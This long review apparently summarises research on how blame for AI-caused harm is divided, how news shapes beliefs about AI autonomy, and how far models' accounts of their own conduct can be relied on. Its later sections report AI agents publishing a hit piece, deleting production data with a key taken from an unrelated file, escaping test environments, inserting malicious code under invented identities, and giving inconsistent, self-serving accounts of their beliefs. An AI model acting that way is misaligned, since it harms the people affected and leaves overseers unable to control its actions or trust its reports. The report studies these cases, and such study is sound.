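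In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, readers gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the model 70 and the user 28. When the story described a single AI, the user received 50 for the same request. A firm could therefore reduce the blame on a user, perhaps without meaning to, by describing the system's parts in more detail. When the user had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made almost no difference.

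The comparisons with the original story are less certain than those within an experiment, because Carro and Lagnado recruited a new group of participants for each experiment and the later groups were several years older on average.

### How blame leaks to users and victims

Nguyen and colleagues studied who jurors blame when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and judge two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files.

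In the first of the experiment's three phases, the mock jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last phase, the jurors learned a rule for dividing damages and answered again, while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

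In the first phase, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. This was true of the manuscript and the deleted files, where they assigned the AI some fault in nearly 40% of judgments, compared with 10% to 16% in the other two cases.

Jurors disagreed about how independent the AI was. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting files without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame its company separately. Another gave it 35% and noted that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

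Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured leakage against two benchmarks for where that share should go.

The absolute benchmark assigns the AI's whole share to the deployer, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. Leakage is then how many percentage points the victim and the user gain between the first and second answers.

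The proportional benchmark keeps the shares of the three remaining parties in the same ratio to one another. If the AI had a share of *a* per cent, each of the other shares is multiplied by 100 / (100 − *a*). Leakage is the amount by which the combined share of the victim and the user exceeds their combined benchmark share. American courts usually use the same method to reassign the share of a defendant who can't pay.

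One juror in the manuscript case first gave 15% to the AI, then changed the other shares as follows.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| Absolute benchmark | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Compared with the absolute benchmark, the victim gained 15 points and the user 10, so the leakage was 25 points. Compared with the proportional benchmark, they gained 13.2 and 3.8, a total of 17. Both totals are higher than the AI's original 15 points because the juror also reduced the deployer's share from 40% to 30%. If a juror did this to the makers in the refund case, their $36,000 under comparative negligence would fall to $30,000.

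Another juror began with the same shares but ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. That is a leakage of 8 points on the absolute benchmark and none on the proportional one, because the juror had raised all three shares in proportion.

Many jurors did something similar, which is why the study's estimate runs from 27% to 73%. On the absolute benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that gave the AI some fault. On the proportional benchmark, it leaked in 26 of 95 (two judgments gave the AI all the fault, which makes the calculation impossible). The range reflects two opinions about who should take the AI's share, so a larger sample would not narrow it. The higher figure is right for someone who thinks a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors became harsher toward victims and users, since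 it leaves out jurors who kept the same balance of blame.

Neither figure is a share of all jurors or all judgments. Blame leaked in 18% of the 389 usable judgments by the absolute benchmark and 7% by the proportional one. Some of that movement may also come from jurors reconsidering their first answers, which Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out because they had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list.

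Telling jurors about the money had little effect. Jurors who learned of a rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence, moved across the cut-off in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 for jurors who had not heard of the rule.

### Names and personalities

Firms can also make an AI seem autonomous by giving it a human character. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and concludes that human-like behaviour makes people more inclined to see a machine as a moral agent.

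Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether describing an AI as a person moves blame. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had either put high-status people first for vaccines or censored important news. Some of them also read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. These readers blamed the AI more, but they didn't blame its company or programmers any less.

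Another 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For some of them, Joo called the AI Tony and said it had "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions", which is close to a claim of autonomy. Those readers blamed the AI more and the company less than the other readers did.

The difference between these results probably comes from how Joo measured blame. Readers of the story about Tony had to divide 100% of the responsibility, so any extra blame for the AI reduced someone else's share. Readers who heard about the AI's hobbies rated each party on a separate scale and could blame everyone. Tony's effect on the company's share of the blame was barely significant, and only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In all of Joo's experiments, the company received more blame than the AI.

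Calling an AI a tool doesn't stop people from blaming it. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which people held an AI driving assistant partly responsible for what happened even though they agreed it was merely a tool. They did not hold a navigation instrument without AI responsible.

### AI "employees"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on job titles. Its lead author is at Boston University, and its three other authors work at the research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on AI. The paper surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

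Of these managers, 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to find the errors that Wiles and colleagues had planted in the same five documents. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

For the managers as a whole, the description made no significant difference to any of the main results. It had an effect only among managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. The table gives approximate results for that group.

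| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for an extra review that could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The 16% that press reports often quote is the fall in accuracy. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) puts the fall in errors found at 18% and attributes it to "a study of more than 1,200 managers", without mentioning that the effect appeared only in a minority of them. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also leaves this out, and adds that managers given an AI employee worried more about their jobs, although the March draft of the paper found no such effect. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org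 Chart?* explains that most of the differences were insignificant.

If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations that list AI agents, that group had fewer than 190 people, or about 60 for each description. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, industry and the manager's own use of AI did not explain the result. But they did not randomly assign which organisations listed AI agents, so the experiment can't show that putting an agent on a chart makes managers careless.

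The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the AI and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Managers could reasonably check a new tool's work more carefully than an established colleague's, and feel more responsible for documents they had drafted themselves.

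Wiles thinks the label has its effect through this change from author to supervisor. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares it to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then perhaps coming to believe that Steve made the mistake. One manager told the researchers that people at their organisation already talk this way about an AI agent called Kevin, asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

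### Handing dishonest work to an AI

People might also behave worse if an AI does the dishonest part for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In two of them, with about 1,400 Americans in total, participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it.

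| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number the program should report | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants cheated most when they could ask a machine for profit without saying how to get it. Köbis and colleagues think this spares people the discomfort of openly telling the machine to lie.

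A vague request may also protect people from others' blame. In Carro and Lagnado's story, a user who asked only for money received a blame rating of 50, compared with 87 for one who ordered the hacking. The two studies suggest that a manager who wants a dishonest result has reason to set a profit target and let the software decide how to meet it. Neither study tested this directly, though, and readers would presumably blame a user more if they knew the user had hoped for a crime.

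Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for human helpers as well as for language models. In the die-roll task, participants were no more likely to ask the models to cheat than to ask the humans. But human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar task about paying tax.

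Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The human refusals matter more for the question of blame. People given a dishonest order often refuse, which supports Carro and Lagnado's explanation of why readers judged a person who obeyed an order to hack so harshly.

Delegating a decision may not count against someone by itself. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated others about as well when someone had delegated the decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. They scored 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of considerate behaviour, a difference that was not significant.

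### Why the findings conflict

Some experiments suggest that working with an AI increases the blame on people. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about wrongdoing by a two-member team at a lender, such as discrimination against loan applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

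Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 percentage points more of the responsibility when the other team member was an AI rather than a person. In one of the experiments, participants imagined being on the team and assigned themselves 48% of the responsibility when working with an AI and 41% when working with a human colleague.

This seems to contradict Carro and Lagnado's finding that readers blamed the AI more than its user, but the two studies made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with a person in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who worked with an AI to one who worked with a colleague. Both results can be true at once. The participants who took 48% took more than they would have beside a colleague, but slightly less than they gave the AI.

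The stories also differed in how clearly they identified who made the decision. Carro and Lagnado said plainly that the AI had chosen to hack, while Nyilasy and colleagues left readers to guess who had made the mistake. Readers who have to guess seem to assume that the person was in charge. If so, a firm that says nothing about an AI's role may leave its employee in a moral crumple zone, and saying so when the AI made the choice would be fairer to the employee.

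Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to the belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person. This belief accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 extra points in the experiment that measured it. But participants rated each member's autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame they had already given.

Studies of cars conflict for similar reasons. Nguyen and colleagues cite Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed a driver more than an automated car when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. They also cite Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. When the human in a story also makes a mistake, readers have a reason to blame the human, so the finding that people blame drivers more than cars applies only to some kinds of accident.

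Blame also depends on the type of harm. Carro and Lagnado list studies in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision, but blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. A healthcare study found little difference. One explanation is that people expect different things of machines in each setting. For example, they may expect a robot to save the larger number of people and blame it when it doesn't.

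*Moral reasoning in a digital age* supports this explanation with two experiments about an app that wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the poisoning and could have done so. People also blamed the AI less when the app explained its reasoning, perhaps because they thought the user could then have caught the mistake.

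Leaving the developer out of a story can also raise the blame scores of the others in it. Carro and Lagnado's readers blamed the user less once they could blame the developer. Other people may blame "the AI" when they mean its maker. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors said in the second phase that the maker should now take the AI's share of the blame because a machine can't be held accountable.

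### What invented stories cannot show

In these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI had done and participants accepted it. In real disputes, people usually disagree about what the AI did. Carro and Lagnado's readers knew that the AI had chosen to hack the banks, but the public doesn't know whether Amazon's engineer approved Kiro's deletion. A company that calls its AI autonomous is trying to influence what people believe happened, and some people will distrust what it says. These experiments can't measure how often people believe such a claim.

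Mock jurors also worked alone, in less than an hour, from a paragraph about each case. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers from both sides, then have to agree with one another. A juror who gave an AI 65% of the fault might change their mind after hearing an engineer explain who set its permissions. Nobody can check this against real verdicts, because jurors can't record blame for a party that isn't on the verdict form. In California, AB 316 stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, but jurors may still think of it themselves.

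Blame has consequences at work that it doesn't have in these stories. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants lost nothing by accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan, whereas a real loan officer might lose a bonus or a job. Joo cites a study by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's, so real employees may be less willing to accept blame themselves. Most participants came from English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere may judge machines differently.

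Records from real workplaces could fill some of these gaps. *AI as A Scapegoat* (Chen, Yang and Fu, 2025) studies a Chinese company that used a chatbot alongside its human staff on the shopping platform Taobao. It examines how staff blaming the chatbot affects customers' ratings and purchases, but the abstract gives no results. Staff are probably most likely to blame the chatbot after it has made a mistake, so a low rating could be a response to the mistake rather than the excuse. The study uses a statistical method to try to separate the two.

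## What the public comes to believe

People who follow the news have to work out for themselves how much an AI did alone, often from a headline and a few paragraphs, whereas readers in experiments on blame are told. Their conclusion may depend on what they already think AI can do, how reporters describe the event, and whether they see a correction. Recent surveys measure people's expectations fairly well, and a few experiments have tested the effect of wording. There is much less evidence about the effect of corrections to news about AI.

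### What people think AI can do

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. A Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the groups disagreed about the future.

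| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

Anthropic's staff use the strongest models every day, but they work for a company that benefits from high expectations, so the gap doesn't prove that the public is behind. The 39% also leaves out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the public sample depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%.

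Other surveys suggest that most Americans know a reasonable amount about AI, but not in depth. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that most knew a moderate amount about what it can do. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but only 44% thought so of service and support. Respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Some people now judge AI from experience at work. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that, in a July 2026 poll, one worker in five said AI did all or nearly all of some task that a colleague or contractor used to do.

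These figures measure beliefs about ability rather than autonomy. Someone who thinks AI is good at research may imagine it either working alone for a week or answering a scientist's questions one at a time.

### Whether wording changes beliefs

Wasserziehr and others worry that describing AI in human terms leads people to misjudge it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. About half the participants read articles with human-like wording, for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read the same facts in plainer words, for example that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

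Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. They also answered questions about human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be with and without an effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of wording and one was inconclusive.

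A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. After a single reading session, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but they held users and developers about as responsible as before. The result on safety testing is less certain because the questions before and after reading were different.

Describing an AI as autonomous can make people see AI in general as more of a threat. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from four experiments with 2,702 people, in which an AI was described as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as autonomous had no effect on which policies people supported. Describing it as sentient also made people think it was more autonomous, so a news story about a machine with feelings could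 lead readers to overestimate the machine's independence, even if the reporter never mentions autonomy.

These results make sense if readers care more about what happened than about how the report is worded. Hou and colleagues changed the style but not the facts. Carro and Lagnado changed who had chosen to hack the banks, and readers blamed the user much less. A reporter may do little harm by writing that an AI "decided" to delete data, but could badly mislead readers by leaving out that an engineer had turned off approvals.

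Neither Hou and colleagues nor Pauketat and colleagues tested the effect of reading similar stories for months. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans came to describe AI in more human terms between May 2023 and August 2024. About 12,000 people completed the phrase "AI is like" during that time. A language model scored each answer by whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "teacher" scored as more human than "library". Human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, and people who used warmer, more human metaphors tended to trust AI more. News reports may have contributed, but many people were also getting used to chatbots that talk like a person, and the study can't separate the two effects.

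### Moltbook

Most Americans think it is important to be able to tell whether AI or a person made something, but many doubt that they can (Pew Research Center, 2025). This was especially hard on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, which opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model browse and post by itself. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines outgrow human control.

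People had several ways of taking part in Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A security flaw let people post as any agent. A researcher traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never appeared on the site.

Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, usually every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post at fairly regular intervals. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and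 the rest were unclear.

The method can misclassify an accident as human influence. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, but its owner's computer is off for a day, so the gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours. The average gap is 10 hours and the standard deviation is about 10.4, so the ratio of standard deviation to average is just above 1, although nobody told the agent what to post.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which agents had to log in again. But the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. In one passage, it was the agents that people were steering, because the others had to wait for their owners to notice. In another, it was the agents on timers, because they needed no help. The check therefore supports the method less than Li suggests.

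*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives almost the opposite estimate, that people partly steered 15% to 20% of active posters and most agents were fully autonomous. That estimate relies on posting patterns and what owners disclosed in their profiles, so it could miss owners who wanted their agents to look independent. Both estimates count agents rather than posts. In Li's data, the autonomous agents typically posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones, so they probably wrote more than 15.3% of the posts.

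Even a perfectly regular agent may be following a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. An owner could tell an agent to preach a new religion and then leave it alone for a week. The agent would choose its own words without anyone's approval, but the owner would have given it the idea of preaching.

Li traced six themes that made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with agents that posted irregularly, and the habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions. This doesn't prove that people wrote the posts, but it does mean that anyone who cited them as a sign of machine consciousness had no good evidence that machines had come up with the ideas.

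Some researchers studied the site without establishing whether people or software were posting. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests that software ran the account, but the researchers did not verify that all the accounts were non-human.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

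Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026 one of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the task was open only to human contributors. A blog post then appeared under the agent's name, accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* described the post as retaliation. In his own post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that an agent "of unknown ownership" had acted autonomously.

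The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to free software by itself. They had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between several AI models. They said they had not asked for the attack or read it before it went online, and they apologised to Shambaugh.

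The operator therefore set the agent's general goal, gave it the means to publish and could have stopped it. The claim that the agent itself chose to attack Shambaugh rests on the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny ordering it. If the denial is true, the early reports were right that an agent had done something harmful that nobody requested. They still left out the operator, who had let it publish without checking what it wrote. The agent's instructions and a full record of its session would show whether the operator had encouraged the attack indirectly.

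Later accounts did not always include the operator. The AI Incident Database lists the agent, MJ Rathbun, as one of its own deployers, next to an "unknown deployer", although an agent doesn't deploy itself. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), published more than a month after the operator came forward, opens with the case but doesn't mention the operator. Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, counted the case as part of a pattern of AI systems turning against people. Ars Technica's story about the agent had a different problem. The technology site withdrew it because it contained quotations that AI had made up, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

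### "Rogue" and "escape"

Krueger was writing about "rogue AI" months before the testing incidents of summer 2026. By August, Ahmed (2026) was objecting in *‘Going rogue’* to the phrase and to the claim that models "escape" as if they were prisoners. Ahmed argued that this language benefits AI companies, because people who think agents act alone will stop holding anyone responsible.

The evidence gives that argument little support. In Carro and Lagnado's study, readers blamed a careless developer heavily even when the AI had chosen the crime. In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, 47% of American respondents put holding AI companies legally liable for harm among their top three proposals for making AI benefit humanity, more than chose any other proposal. But neither study measured how people reacted to the summer's headlines.

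"Escape" fairly describes what OpenAI's model did, since it got past a barrier, but Anthropic's models used an internet connection that people had left open. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* blurred this difference. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the entry in its online monitor of AI incidents and labelled the text as AI-generated. According to the entry, models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all "autonomously escaped" and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's models had broken out of a sealed test and attacked Hugging Face, but they did neither.

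More careful reports described what the agents did. Ahmed quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that an agent in one of its tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute noted that such behaviour had appeared "without specific prompting". Its description is more alarming than the word "rogue", and more useful, because other maintainers can learn from it what to look for.

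Critics of the word can understate AI autonomy. Anil Seth said the agents in Anthropic's case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". People had told them to break into a practice machine, but one carried on after recognising that its target was a real company.

### How a first account can last

Reporters attributed the missile strike on the school in Minab mainly to human error. Months later, in June 2026, an entry in the OECD's monitor was still headed *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*. Its text, also AI-generated, describes Claude as "reportedly involved" but mentions "uncertainty about the exact use". The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

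The entry has some basis, since Maven, which includes Claude, reportedly recommended the site. But "implicated" suggests much more than the published evidence supports. Someone who saw only the headline would not learn about the uncertainty or the outdated military record.

Neither Hou and colleagues nor Pauketat and colleagues tested corrections, so their experiments can't show whether later reports about Minab or Moltbook changed many minds. Older research on memory gives some reason to doubt that they did. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that flammable materials had been in a cupboard where a warehouse fire began, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still used the materials to explain the fire, though less often if the correction also gave another cause.

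If beliefs about AI work the same way, a newspaper correcting the claim that Claude chose the school should deny the claim and also explain the outdated record. Researchers could test this with the Matplotlib case by giving all readers the first reports, telling only some of them about the operator, and asking everyone a week later who was responsible.

### Fear and complacency

People can overstate or understate AI's autonomy. Many were amazed or frightened by what AI agents appeared to do on Moltbook, though the agents may have done little of it themselves. The excitement did harm. People bid up the price of a related cryptocurrency by 1,800%, according to Li, and the question of whether the agents were conscious drew attention away from a security flaw that let strangers post in the agents' names.

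Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* shows how reassurance can also mislead people. It sensibly compares a "rogue" agent to a navigation app that sends a car through a playground to save time. But it then tells readers they can "sleep easy" because such incidents usually stay inside test environments and because consumer and business tools require a person to confirm risky actions. In fact, the summer's agents reached real companies, the agent at PocketOS deleted live data without asking, and experienced users of Claude Code often turn approvals off.

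For someone who uses an agent, underestimating its autonomy is probably a worse mistake than overestimating it. A person who wrongly fears that an agent will rebel may miss out on some useful help, but one who wrongly assumes it will ask before acting may give it access to the only copy of their data. For investors and lawmakers, overestimating autonomy can be just as harmful, because they may spend money or write rules to stop a machine from doing something that people were doing.

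Overstated claims of AI autonomy may also lead people to doubt accurate ones. Someone who learned in February that people were behind much of Moltbook had some reason to dismiss the accurate reports in July that a model had broken into Hugging Face. None of these surveys followed the same people from one event to the other, so they can't show how often that happened.

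## How far a model's account of its own conduct can be relied on

Some of the most widely quoted statements about what an AI system did come from the system itself. People asked Claude to account for itself after the Minab strike and after the PocketOS deletion, and writers published its answers as remorse or confession. Both answers mixed information the model could read with claims that it could not have known to be true or that nobody can check.

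### What a model has to go on

When a model answers a question about its own conduct, it can draw on the text in front of it, its training, and perhaps limited access to its own internal states (the numbers it computes while producing each word).

For an agent, the text usually includes its instructions, the commands it has run and their results. The model can read this record, but so can anyone else who has it. In a long task, the software may save space by replacing the older part of the record with a summary, and the model then loses the details. Training adds general knowledge, including many examples of people explaining themselves and apologising.

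Many copies of Claude run at once for different customers, and one copy has no record of what another did unless some software passes it on. *Why You Can’t Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* argues that names like Claude and Grok create the illusion of a single individual with self-knowledge. After xAI's chatbot Grok had been offline, it gave several conflicting reasons for its absence, and NBC reported some of them as if they came from a person with a consistent point of view.

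### Claude's answer about Minab

The journalist Shane Harris asked Claude how it felt about the US military using it to select targets. He read the answer to an audience in Amsterdam on 13 April 2026, according to *When An AI Said No*. Claude called this use "genuinely troubling" and said it was as far as it could imagine from what it was trained for. It also said the air strikes had been linked to the deaths of more than 170 children at a school in Tehran.

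The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* points out that the school was in Minab, a 16-hour drive from Tehran, and that many of the dead were adults. The magazine calls Claude's errors lies, but a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The errors suggest that Claude pieced its answer together badly from news reports.

Claude could not have known what part it had played in the strike. Harris was talking to a copy in an ordinary chat, while the military's copy ran inside Palantir's software. Nothing suggests the chat copy could see the military's records. Anthropic could not have trained Claude to know the answer either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026).

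Harris's question assumed that the military was using Claude to select targets and asked only how Claude felt about it. Claude accepted the assumption. A writer for Fair Observer's *Outside The Box* put the same question to Claude and got a similar answer in different words. The same model would tend to give similar answers to the same question whether or not it had any part in the Minab strike, so the consistency doesn't show that the answers were sincere, and they are not evidence about the strike. Nobody has a record that could be used to check whether Claude was troubled.

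### The PocketOS agent's confession

The PocketOS agent was in a better position, because it could probably still read its instructions and the commands it had run. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked it why it had deleted the data. He published the reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and described it as "the agent on the record, in writing". The table separates what the agent could have read from what it added.

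| What the agent wrote | What could support it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the storage volume | The log of its commands |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane's messages |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | The absence of that step from the log |
| It was under a rule against destructive commands | The text of its instructions |
| It guessed that only the test copy would be affected | Its reasoning from before the deletion, if the software saved it |
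| It wanted to "fix" the login problem | The same reasoning, if saved |
| It didn't understand what it was doing | Nothing anyone can check directly |

The agent's account was slightly wrong even about the rule it quoted, which it could read. That rule forbids destructive "git" commands, which change the saved history of a program's code. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. A news story reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) then described the rule as covering all destructive or irreversible commands, and reported that the agent had admitted violating every safety rule it had.

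The published confession also never mentions the access key that the agent took from an unrelated file, although the log would show it.

The motives are plausible, since an agent that runs into a login problem and then deletes something may well have been trying to solve the problem. But Crane asked for an explanation after the deletion, when the agent had both the rules and the result to work from, and anyone with the same text could have written a similar confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that earlier studies have found AI agents telling users what they seem to want to hear. Crane could test the confession by giving the log to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion as its own. If the second model gave the same motives, the first confession would not be evidence that the agent had any special knowledge of why it acted.

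A model can blame itself fluently without understanding its mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which answer a teenager had written, then revealed the correct choice and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. In separate sessions on the same task, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

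### How Anthropic tested a stated belief

Anthropic had a harder problem with Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote during its attack that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, the company assumed the model believed what it wrote. In September, it reported four kinds of test.

During the attack, Mythos 5 almost never recognised responses from outside systems as real, but separate copies of the model recognised most of them when shown them one at a time. The internal research model had the same problem to a lesser degree. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real while deciding whether the internet was simulated, but a separate copy labelled 66% of the same evidence as real.

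In the reruns that began just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real made the model write that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. If it had been willing to attack mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, attacks should have become less common as that belief weakened. The belief may still have played some part, since the model abandoned its original route when a message stated outright that the system was live.

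Anthropic then paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that share was near zero. The share jumped back to about 40% after the software replaced part of the record with a summary, so the model's stated belief depended partly on which text it could still read.

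Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% normally. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Anthropic concluded that when two answers contradicted each other, at least one could not be an honest report of the model's beliefs.

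Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to sway in the other direction. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to attack the real company it had found. When asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation. That answer was correct, but it doesn't show that the model knew this during the attack, because the second question may have led it to consider permission for the first time.

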